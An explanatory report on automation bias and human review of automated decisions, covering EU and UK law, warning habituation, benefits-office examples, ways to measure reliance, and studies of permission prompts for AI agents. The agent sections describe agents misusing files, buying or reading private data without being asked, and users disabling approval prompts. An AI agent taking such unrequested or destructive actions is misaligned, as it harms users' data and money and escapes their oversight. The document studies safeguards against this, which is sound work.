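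### Meaningful human involvement

EU data protection law addresses the quality of a review. With some exceptions, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An office could easily avoid this rule if any click by an official counted as a human decision.

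European data protection regulators require human involvement to be more than a token gesture. Their 2018 guidelines, which Privacy International relies on, state that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered such a review in 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud. Uber argued that members of its risk team had investigated after the software raised an alert. The court found that the review was little more than a "symbolic act" because the team had not examined all the relevant information, the drivers had no chance to give their side, and Uber had not shown that the team had the necessary knowledge.

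The EU's highest court went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank made the final decision on a loan, but a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The court held that producing the score could itself be an automated decision. Under this reasoning, an office can't rely on having a reviewer if the reviewer almost always follows the score. A system like Poland's, where clerks changed fewer than 1 in 100 results, would be hard to defend.

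Privacy International wants the ICO to follow the same approach and to take IPIC's unequal controls into account. The argument about unequal controls is plausible but untested. An official who has to choose a reason from a menu still has the authority to reject the recommendation, and the 2018 guidelines do not require rejecting to be as quick as accepting. The complaint is closer to the Uber case where it argues that the people affected can't comment on IPIC's recommendations and that officials get no clear guidance on how to weigh the evidence. The tracking tool looks even harder to defend, because officials apparently could not change the harm score at all.

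UK law has changed since the complaint. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". Any assessment of this must include how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act allows more solely automated decisions than before, if people can find out about them, comment, contest them and ask for a human to intervene. It keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Privacy International argues that both Home Office tools would fail the new rules too.

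The ICO's *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, which predates the new Act, directly addresses automation bias. It warns that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. A time-stamped click is therefore weak evidence of a meaningful review. A note of which document decided the case would be better evidence, but an office that requires one only when officials reject a recommendation will have none for the recommendations they accept.

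### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has more specific rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in migration, policing and public benefits. Article 14 requires the companies or public bodies that develop such a system ("providers") to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to remain aware of automation bias and to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use the system ("deployers") to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

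These duties have been postponed. The Act as passed in 2024 would have applied most of them from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as migration, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The 2024 text also gives public authorities until August 2030 to make many older systems comply. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so for now it is more useful to someone challenging a government decision in the EU. The AI Act does not bind the Home Office.

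A screen like IPIC's might satisfy Article 14's wording on overrides, because officials have a button for rejecting recommendations. The article does not expressly require equal accept and override controls. But it does require effective oversight, so a regulator could still argue that an override option is ineffective if it is so slow or risky to use that few people choose it.

### Awareness without better conditions

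Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 is apparently the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise the Act for making providers responsible for enabling awareness of the bias and for not dealing adequately with design and context as causes of it. A provider can change the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, training and how the organisation treats mistakes. The Act's criteria for classifying a system as high-risk also don't include whether its design encourages automation bias.

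Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty as a requirement to notify people. A provider might add a paragraph about automation bias to the manual and leave the screen unchanged. Experiments give little reason to expect that to help much, since neither the warning in the space-capsule study nor the training course in Pakistan was enough to prevent errors.

The Act can be read more strictly. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because oversight has to be effective, providers should have to take measures that actually reduce automation bias. They also think deployers plausibly share the duty to enable awareness of it, at least for the causes deployers control, although Article 26 does not mention automation bias. An agency that built its own software, as the Home Office says it did with IPIC, would be both provider and deployer under the Act, so it could not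 pass responsibility to a supplier.

A stricter duty could also cause harm if providers respond by making people too suspicious of recommendations. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the Act names only the bias towards following machines, so a provider may find it safer to encourage too many overrides than too few. Rejecting good recommendations would then harm the deployer and the people affected. Where most recommendations are right, as in the benefits office, that harm could outweigh the gain.

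The duty will be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and a single wrong decision isn't enough to prove automation bias, since the reviewer might have made the same mistake without the system. Repeating the review as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely mainly on expert witnesses, who could study the instructions given to reviewers and check time stamps for suspiciously fast decisions.

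Sometimes people disagree about which decisions were wrong. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer and colleagues, a hiring system selects three of ten women and four of ten men for interviews. Its provider considers a group's selection rate fair if it is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so it fails this test. The employer may still consider the process fair, and a court applying discrimination law would not have to use the provider's threshold. Without an agreed right answer, it is hard to prove that a reviewer who accepted the system's selection relied on it too much.

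Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards being written for the Act refer to current research on automation bias. The standards could also set requirements for the accept and override controls, which would be easier to check than reviewers' awareness of the bias. An inspector can count the steps needed to accept and to override, and see which choice requires a reason or a supervisor's approval, without knowing what the reviewer was thinking or which decision was right.

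## Repeated prompts and where to spend friction

Officials respond differently to the steps on a review screen as they repeat them. An official who has to name the document that decides a claim will probably read the file on the first day. By the hundredth claim, the official may have learned that the screen always accepts "bank statement" and may type it without looking. The step also takes time every day, so when the queue grows, officials have less time to read and more reason to click through. A single-session experiment can't measure how strong these effects become over months of work.

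### Seventy warnings in three weeks

Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something they encounter repeatedly. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured it in a field experiment with 102 students, who installed and ranked three phone apps each weekday for three weeks. Before each download, a warning listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers told the students to refuse any app with one of four dangerous permissions, such as deleting their photos, and the students had passed a quiz on these four permissions.

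Each student saw about 70 warnings, more than a third of which listed a dangerous permission. At the start, students rejected 87% of the dangerous apps. After three weeks, the rate was 55% for students whose warnings always looked the same and 76% for those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

Some of the decline may have come from students learning that nothing bad happened when they ignored a warning. But both groups could learn that, so it can't easily explain the 21-point gap between them. Changing the warning's appearance seems to have slowed habituation without stopping it. In a separate laboratory experiment using brain scans and eye tracking, Vance and colleagues found that attention to warnings fell over a working week but partly recovered between days. This gives some support to breaks and job rotation for reviewers.

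Habituation can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* describes three experiments in which people who had grown used to ordinary notifications paid less attention to security warnings. Staff in the benefits office may therefore click through a new confirmation box as quickly as any other from the first day, unless it looks different or requires a different action.

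### Agents that ask before acting

Programmers who use AI agents may see more prompts in a day than those students saw in three weeks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

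Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97 in 100 requests were safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than single commands. The 39% isn't a count of errors caught, because people can also reject a plan when they prefer another method.

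Better evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent on a coding task. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. The fall from 17% to 5% may also overstate habituation, since people who approve everything quickly would reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. About 83% of testers missed the command early in a session, so even if habituation caused the whole fall, it would explain only a small part of the problem, and showing fewer prompts would not be enough to fix it.

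Many users bypass the prompts. About 62% of Claude Code's users have at some point turned them off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with prompts turned off. Nearly half of the users of its command-line version have written rules that approve some commands in advance, and most of these rules are broad enough to let the agent run almost anything.

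Programmers give more mixed accounts of how they respond. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they had become less careful over time, and 21% said they approved by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" as similar requests kept coming. Another, who had three hours to deliver some code, said they tested and released it without reading any of it.

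People tend to overstate how careful they are, so the true share who have become less careful is probably higher. Salerno and colleagues also warn against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals. Someone who has clicked "allow" 50 times may have been tired or in a hurry, and may not want the software to allow the same thing in future.

### What went wrong in 290 reports

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (April 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, including demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that had not yet done damage. Problems with user review were a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking, which programmers call "YOLO mode" ("you only live once"). In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the request. At least six reports involved both problems.

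These two problems need different remedies. Fewer prompts might help a programmer who approves everything automatically, but a more attentive programmer would still learn little from an uninformative prompt. A request to run a file called "setup.py", for example, looks routine whatever the file contains. More friction on such a prompt would only make people look longer at text that doesn't show the danger. Putting the facts on the screen, as Hossain and colleagues did, is more likely to help.

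People are more likely to publicly report a deleted hard drive than a day when automatic approval worked perfectly, so the counts don't measure how risky YOLO mode is. Prompts might not have prevented the 80 cases, since the same users might have clicked "approve".

### Prompts, automatic review and standing rules

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026), Ting Yan compared three ways to handle an agent's requests. The 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. Seven actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

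One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a language model allowed 8 of the 18 actions and sent the other 10 to the person. A third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing whether the agent should go ahead, ask each time or never act for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Design | People | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time |
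|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for every action | 34 | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| Automatic review | 44 | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| User-written rules | 35 | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

After adjustment, the rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer unrequested actions than prompts for everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference between the rules and automatic review was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan assigned some of the rules group later, without randomization, but the result was similar among the randomly assigned participants.

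The rules did little because people seldom used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the agent then asked about actions they hadn't requested, they approved two thirds of them. The agent's requests for private data that day all involved actions nobody had requested, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without interfering with the task, but only 10 of the 35 people chose it. Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, which is a reason not to judge a permission system by how its users feel about it.

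The automatic review group is a small test of whether people look harder at a few suspicious requests than at many ordinary ones. The model sent all seven unrequested actions to the person, so people should have refused seven of every ten prompts in this group. They still approved 46% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw all 18 actions. Showing only selected requests therefore reduced the number of prompts but did not make people visibly more careful with the ones they saw.

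Both results are limited because eighteen prompts are too few for much fatigue to build up and no real money or data was at risk. Some participants may also have found an unrequested action helpful. In every group, more than 80% of those asked let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight.

### A drug alert that worked too well

Friction that people can't easily get past can itself cause harm. Between August 2006 and February 2007, a randomized trial at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia tested an alert about warfarin, a blood thinner, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which together raise the risk of bleeding. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues report results for 1,981 clinicians in *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2010).

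Doctors can dismiss an ordinary pop-up warning with a click. Those who got the "hard stop" had to call the pharmacy to continue with the order, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Responses were successful for 57.2% of 194 alerts in the hard-stop group, compared with 13.5% of 148 in the control group. At the control group's rate, the 194 alerts would have produced about 26 successes, so the hard stop added about 85.

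Penn Medicine reported that the university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group received treatment late. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. All four needed the drug immediately, but none were harmed.

Whether 85 changed orders were worth four delays depends on how many patients would otherwise have bled, which the success rate does not measure. A changed order isn't always a better one, either. But the trial shows that strong friction can block right decisions as well as wrong ones, even when it is rare (only about 4% of the prescriptions for these drugs triggered an alert). A hospital that uses a hard stop needs a quick way past it for patients who can't wait, like the recorded bypass Jarmak recommends for urgent approvals.

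### Friction on the riskiest cases

Designers can limit friction to cases where mistakes would be harmful, hard to reverse or likely. In the benefits office, these might be refusals that would leave a family without income, or claims for which the software reports low confidence. For an AI agent, they might be payments or deletions without a backup. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that designers should treat expert attention as scarce and save it for decisions that need human judgment. They draw on earlier research and do not test the proposal.

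In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, about 77% of respondents said they already checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others. The researchers suggest that prompts should state whether an action can be undone and require stronger confirmation if it can't.

The office can save time by adding friction only to the riskiest claims. Suppose it adds a 30-second step to all 1,000 claims, 100 of which have wrong recommendations, and overreliance falls by 20 points, from 60% to 40%. The step takes 500 minutes in total and prevents 20 wrong acceptances. Now suppose the office adds the step only to the riskiest 200 claims, which contain 70 of the wrong recommendations. If overreliance on those claims falls by the same 20 points, the step takes 100 minutes and prevents 14 wrong acceptances.

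| Claims with friction | Wrong recommendations among them | Time | Wrong acceptances prevented | Minutes per acceptance prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 100 | 500 min | 20 | 25 |
| Riskiest 200 | 70 | 100 min | 14 | 7 |
| Other 800 | 30 | 400 min | 6 | 67 |

Extending the step from the riskiest 200 claims to the rest takes 400 minutes and prevents six more wrong acceptances. The office should do it only if preventing each one is worth more than an hour of an official's time.

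This comparison assumes that friction works equally well however often officials encounter it. If they get so used to a step on every claim that its effect halves, the step prevents only 10 wrong acceptances. Friction on 200 of the 1,000 claims would then prevent more errors than friction on all of them, provided it keeps its full effect at that lower frequency. This is only a possibility, because no experiment has measured how fast the effect wears off at different frequencies.

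Choosing which claims get friction matters even more if friction also raises underreliance from 5% to 8%, which was enough to increase total errors in the earlier example. Among the riskiest 200 claims, 130 recommendations are right and 70 are wrong. Adding the same step to these claims prevents 14 wrong acceptances and adds about 4 wrong rejections, so total errors fall from 105 to about 95.

The selection doesn't have to be very accurate to help. If *w* is the share of selected recommendations that are wrong, friction with these effects reduces errors when

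20 × *w* > 3 × (1 − *w*)

This holds when *w* is above 13%. Choosing claims at random would give 10%, which is too low, while the riskiest 200 give 35%. An office can estimate *w* from old claims before it changes the screen.

### Undo in place of confirmation

Reviewers don't have to approve an action in advance if someone can reverse it afterwards. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, on this principle. An agent works without asking, but the system keeps its changes separate from the user's real files until the user accepts or discards them. After each command, the agent sees which files have changed and can go back to an earlier state. The system still asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files, because nobody can undo a password leak.

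On 112 routine tasks, users of this design had to respond an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for ordinary Claude Code, and the success rates were about the same. Zhong and colleagues also created 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a cleanup script that deleted documents. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the damage as normal, but the user could still have discarded the changes.

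A program answered the prompts in these tests, and the projects were tiny, so the results show that damage stayed reversible but not that a person would have reversed it. A user who has to accept a hundred changed files at the end of a session faces another approval prompt, with much more to read. That batch may be easier to judge than a hundred separate requests, because related changes appear together. But the user could also accept it all with one careless click, as with Cigna's batches of 50 denials.

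An undo option also has to last until someone notices the mistake. In the incidents and attacks where Zhong and colleagues could determine when users noticed, 83% were noticed immediately, 10% only later and 8% not at all. The benefits office could delay sending refusal letters until the end of the day, which would help an official who remembers a missed document an hour later, but not if the mistake is discovered only when the claimant receives the letter. For those later discoveries, the office needs a quick way to restore payments, though even then a family without savings may already have missed the rent.

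Ting Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. Routine cases then need no click, but approval becomes the default, which carries the same risk as a pre-ticked box. The countdown therefore suits actions that would do little harm if nobody was watching.

### Leaving routine cases to software

Software can also reduce prompts by deciding the routine cases. In August 2026, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for Claude Code on most of its subscription plans. A separate program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it returns to asking for approval. In October, Anthropic said it would extend auto mode to most of its other Claude apps.

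The automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) that Anthropic showed its testers, including 800 that a person had approved. People refused only 6 of the dangerous commands that the check let through, so replacing their approval with the check would have lost very little on this set. But Anthropic does not report how many safe commands the check would have blocked in the same test, so the comparison leaves out false alarms.

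Weaker evidence from real use supports the same conclusion. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of work they did.

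Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is sensible only if they review such changes better than Anthropic's testers reviewed commands, which they may do if the requests are rare, clearly explained and important to them. Otherwise, an organisation might do better to have both the software and a person check these changes.

The benefits office could similarly add friction to the riskiest 200 claims and let the software decide the other 800. The figures in this table are rounded.

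| Design | Wrong recommendations accepted | Right recommendations rejected | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review without friction | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Friction on all claims | 40 | 72 | 112 |
| Friction on 200, ordinary review of 800 | 46 | 49 | 95 |
| Friction on 200, no review of 800 | 58 | 10 | 68 |

The last design makes the fewest errors because the official in this example adds more errors than they correct on the 800 low-risk claims. They catch 12 of the 30 wrong recommendations but reject about 38 right ones. A real official would probably reject fewer right recommendations on easy claims. Reviewing the 800 would reduce errors if the official wrongly rejected fewer than 12 (about 1.6%) of the 770 right recommendations. The legal rules on solely automated decisions may forbid this design.

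### Errors outside the selection

If people review only the cases the software is uncertain about, they miss the errors it makes with confidence. Ting Yan found this in a separate test of a language model that sorted an agent's tools by what they could do, such as deleting or spending. The sorting let a user's rules apply to the tools. With a "never" rule in place, the model failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have blocked. Sending its low-confidence answers to a person reduced this only to 11% and raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The model was confident about most of its mistakes, and only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold for asking a person.

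Selecting cases by their consequences avoids some of this problem. An office can see that a decision would stop a family's only income without knowing whether the decision is right. But software can misjudge consequences too, as Yan's test shows, and the text of a command alone may not show what it will do.

In the benefits example, the 800 claims without friction still include 30 wrong recommendations. Officials who know how the office selects claims may take a missing prompt to mean that the software has checked the claim and found it safe. Any mistakes they missed as a result would be errors of omission, as in the breast-screening study. Some programmers interviewed by Salerno and colleagues likewise said they paid less attention to requests when the agent worked inside a restricted environment.

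This could happen even to a conscientious official, because checking the less risky claims may not be worth the effort. Suppose catching an error is worth 20 minutes of the official's time and a check catches half of the errors. By the earlier formula, checking one of the riskiest 200 claims is worth 3.5 minutes, while checking one of the others is worth about 22 seconds, too little to read a file. If officials stopped checking these other claims, they would accept all 30 wrong recommendations instead of 18, an increase of 12. Friction on the riskiest claims prevents 14 wrong acceptances, so nearly all of the reduction in overreliance would disappear.

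An office could add the step to a few randomly chosen low-risk claims so that officials are less reassured when no prompt appears. Adding it to 40 of the 800 would take 20 minutes. Those 40 would contain only one or two wrong recommendations, so the step would prevent almost no errors directly. Its value would depend on whether officials then read the other 760 more carefully, which no experiment described here has tested.

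## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

An office that adds friction to the review of its riskiest claims needs to know whether reviewers then catch more errors and still read the other claims. The quality of review can change completely while the easiest figure to collect, the override rate (the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change), stays the same.

### The limits of an override rate

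Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 20 are wrong. One reviewer overrides exactly those 20 and makes no errors. Another accepts those 20 and overrides 20 correct ones, making 40 errors. Both have an override rate of 2%.

With *a* for the share of recommendations that are right, *o* for overreliance and *u* for underreliance:

override rate = (1 − *a*) × (1 − *o*) + *a* × *u*

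Many combinations of *o* and *u* give the same result. The benefits official overrides 85 of 1,000 recommendations, 40 of them correctly, and makes 105 errors. Another official with 85 overrides would make 15 errors if every override were right and 185 if none were.

A very low override rate can still reveal a problem if the office knows roughly how often the software is wrong. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and officials override only 4%, they must be accepting at least 60% of the wrong ones. Polish job centre clerks changed fewer than 1 in 100 profiles. Nobody has published the share of profiles that were wrong, but if it was 5%, the clerks left more than 80% of the wrong ones unchanged.

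A falling override rate could mean that the software has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking its output. Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing whether reviewers disagree with an AI agent less often as they tire or as the agent's tasks become more complex. A decline within one shift more strongly suggests that reviewers have stopped checking, because software rarely improves that quickly.

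### Time and opened documents

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay constant, and for reviewers who don't ask for more information when the stakes rise. They have not tested how well these signs predict missed errors.

Such records are better at showing that no review took place than at confirming a good one. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, but a claim may stay open for ten minutes because the official has left the desk. A short review can also be a sign of experience. A record that the reviewer opened a document doesn't confirm a good review either, as the space-capsule experiment showed.

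These records also become less informative once managers reward officials for them, because officials can leave files open to look diligent. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge staff performance.

### Taking right advice and resisting wrong advice

Researchers often report how frequently people's final answers match the machine's, or how frequently they switch to its answer after disagreeing. Neither figure accounts for whether the machine was right. A high agreement rate may also mean only that people would have reached the same answers alone.

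Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use two measures that avoid both problems. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right:

RAIR = cases where the person moved to the right answer / all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong:

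RSR = cases where the person kept the right answer / all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose the benefits office uses a commit-first screen and gets these results from 1,000 claims:

| First answer | Recommendation | Claims | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 160 | 115 | 45 |
| Right | Wrong | 60 | 40 | 20 |
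| Right | Right | 740 | 740 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 0 | 40 |

RAIR is 115 / 160, or 72%, and RSR is 40 / 60, or 67%. As in the earlier example, the official accepts 60 of the 100 wrong recommendations and rejects 45 of the 900 right ones. The table also shows that in 20 of the 60 wrong acceptances, the official switched from a right answer to the machine's wrong one, while in the other 40 the official had already made the same mistake. A better order or more friction might prevent some of the 20, but the 40 may require training or a clearer file.

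Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person's first answer and the advice agree. If the final answer matches them, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the machine or on themselves. If it differs from both, they doubt that "reliance" is the right word. Excluding these cases makes sense for studying persuasion, but an office that looked only at RSR would miss two thirds of the wrong recommendations its official accepted.

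The two measures also have to be read together, as Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Half the advice was wrong. Some participants also saw the words that had influenced the AI.

| | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 29.6% | 71.9% |
| Advice with highlighted words | 38.9% | 69.5% |

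People switched to the AI's answer about equally often whether it was right (30% of cases) or wrong (28%), which suggests stubbornness more than discernment. Schemmer and colleagues instead interpret the RSR of 72%, the share of cases in which people resisted wrong advice, as a sign that people could recognise it. With highlighted words, people switched in 39% of cases when the AI was right and 31% when it was wrong, a small improvement.

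A simple check is to add RAIR and RSR and subtract 1. A result of 0 means reviewers switch as readily to wrong advice as to right advice. The advice-only group scores about 0.01, and the benefits official scores 0.39.

### When there is no first answer

RAIR and RSR sort cases by the reviewer's first answer, which only a commit-first screen records. *Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (2022), an earlier paper on the same measures, acknowledges that recording that answer changes the task. Results from a commit-first screen may therefore not apply to an office that shows the recommendation immediately.

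That paper suggests modelling the missing first answers from cases that people decided unaided. An office could more simply hide the recommendation on a random sample of claims. If, on claims the machine gets wrong, officials err 40% of the time without the recommendation and 60% of the time with it, seeing it adds about 20 percentage points to their error rate. This comparison measures only the net effect and can't identify which officials changed their minds.

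First answers also help an office work out how well the official and the machine could do together. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people's results with the best result achievable from the human's and the AI's predictions. In the table above, the official alone makes 200 errors, the machine alone 100, and the two together 105. The machine is right in 160 of their 220 disagreements, so someone who knew only the two answers would do best to always follow the machine.

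Recording the official's confidence could raise that benchmark. If the official feels certain in 50 of the disagreements and is right in 35 of them, following the official in those 50 and the machine everywhere else would leave 80 errors. If an office finds no group of disagreements in which its officials are right more often than the machine, then the disagreements, as recorded, add nothing to the machine's answers.

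### One office, four overreliance rates

Results are hard to compare across studies because researchers use the same words for different calculations. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing ways to classify reliance. Depending on the scheme, a person who starts with a wrong answer and then follows correct advice shows "appropriate reliance", "correct AI reliance" or "beneficial over-reliance".

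Even the review itself uses two definitions of overreliance. The main text describes it as agreeing with wrong advice. A formula in the appendix counts only the cases where the advice led people to change a right first answer to a wrong one, and divides that count by all initial disagreements. The table applies several possible definitions to the benefits official.

| What the rate is divided by | Overreliance | Underreliance |
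|---|---|---|
| All wrong recommendations, or all right ones | 60 / 100 = 60% | 45 / 900 = 5% |
| Only those that contradicted the first answer | 20 / 60 = 33% | 45 / 160 = 28% |
| All initial disagreements, as in the appendix | 20 / 220 = 9% | 45 / 220 = 20% |
| All decisions, counting only changed or kept first answers | 20 / 1,000 = 2% | 45 / 1,000 = 4.5% |

Overreliance is 12 times as high as underreliance under the definitions in the top row, which are used throughout, but less than half as high under the appendix's definitions. Someone comparing two studies could mistake this difference in definitions for a difference between two screens. Researchers could prevent this by publishing the counts for every combination of first answer, advice and final answer, so that anyone can calculate the rate they need.

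The review also found gaps in what researchers measure. Thirteen of the 22 studies reported overreliance, and only eight reported underreliance. Twenty used lay participants, and most measured a single session.

### Planting known errors

To calculate any of these rates, an office has to know which recommendations were wrong. It could have experts decide a random sample of claims again, but if 10% of recommendations are wrong, they would have to review 500 files to find 50 errors. A quicker method is to mix seeded errors, which are recommendations known to be wrong, in with real cases.

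Airports have long used a similar method called threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a passenger's bag. The benefits office could adapt this method.

| Step | Airport | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Create the test | Add a stored image of a weapon to a real bag | Copy an old claim that the machine got wrong, and change the names and dates |
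| Set the frequency | Usually 1% to 4% of bags | One claim in 50 |
| Prevent harm | Remove the image and have the screener inspect the bag again | Cancel the decision before any letter or payment goes out |
| Inform staff | Screeners know about the tests and get immediate feedback | Officials know that tests occur, but not which claims are tests |

If a screener misses the projected threat image, a message appears after a set time, as Hofer and Schwaninger describe in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*. A screener who detects the image inspects the bag again because it could also contain a real weapon.

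If a test uses a copied claim, an official who phones the claimant will discover the test. To avoid this, the office could use only claims that officials can decide from the file, or it could show a wrong recommendation on a live claim, then reveal the test and have the official decide again with the real recommendation. To test people who review an AI agent's commands, the prompt can display a dangerous command that the software will never run.

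Mitchell and colleagues propose planting errors in agents' output and treating misses as a sign that a reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. This is gentler than rewarding or penalising screeners according to their scores, as some airports do.

### Evidence from airport security

The largest study of these tests covers nearly 1.2 million planted images and 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues compared screeners' scores with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted images were also more likely to find the real items, with odds about 1.5 times as high for a score one standard deviation higher.

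The planted images were easier to find than the real items, however, so a screener who catches 90% of them will probably miss more than 10% of real weapons. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) investigated one possible reason, that some planted images look artificial. About one in six did, for instance because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The researchers estimate that removing these flaws would lower the detection rate by only about one percentage point, whereas leaving out images in uncluttered bags lowered it by about ten.

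For the benefits office, this suggests that making test errors as hard to spot as real ones matters more than making the test forms look authentic. An invented claim with one glaring contradiction would make the officials seem better at catching errors than they are. Old claims that the machine got wrong are a better source, but even these may be too easy, because the office knows only about the errors that somebody eventually noticed.

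Scores at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had improved or had learned to recognise the stored images. An office should therefore keep replacing its test claims.

The airport's system also lacked usable data on false alarms, so a screener who stopped every bag would have scored 100%. Seeded errors have the same limitation, because they measure overreliance but not whether reviewers reject correct recommendations.

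Tests can also change the behaviour they measure. People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, so airports use planted images partly to keep screeners alert. If the benefits software is wrong in 10% of claims, planting one error in every 50 claims raises the share of wrong recommendations to about 12%, which officials may hardly notice. If the software is wrong in only 1%, the same tests triple that share, which may make officials more careful than usual.

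Buser and colleagues mention the opposite risk that a screener who learns a suspicious bag is not a test may wrongly assume it is safe. An official who overrides a recommendation and sees no "this was a test" message might likewise conclude the machine was right. Giving all feedback at the end of the day would avoid this but would make the lesson less vivid.

The airport study supports planted tests as a way to measure vigilance, but it does not directly concern automation bias. Its scanners had no automatic explosive detection, so the screeners were searching for weapons themselves rather than checking a machine's recommendation.

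### How many tests are enough

Suppose officials catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, or 60%. The usual approximation for the 95% margin of error, with *p* for the share caught and *n* for the number of tests, is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If reviewers catch the error in 60% of 50 tests, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or about 14 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. With 200 tests, the margin shrinks to about 7 points.

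If one claim in every 50 is a test, an official has to decide 2,500 claims to complete 50 tests. At 20 claims a day, that would take 125 working days, during which the official's habits might change. A team of ten working at the same rate would need less than three weeks. The team's margin of error would be somewhat wider than the formula gives, because results from ten people are less varied than results from 50 separate people would be.

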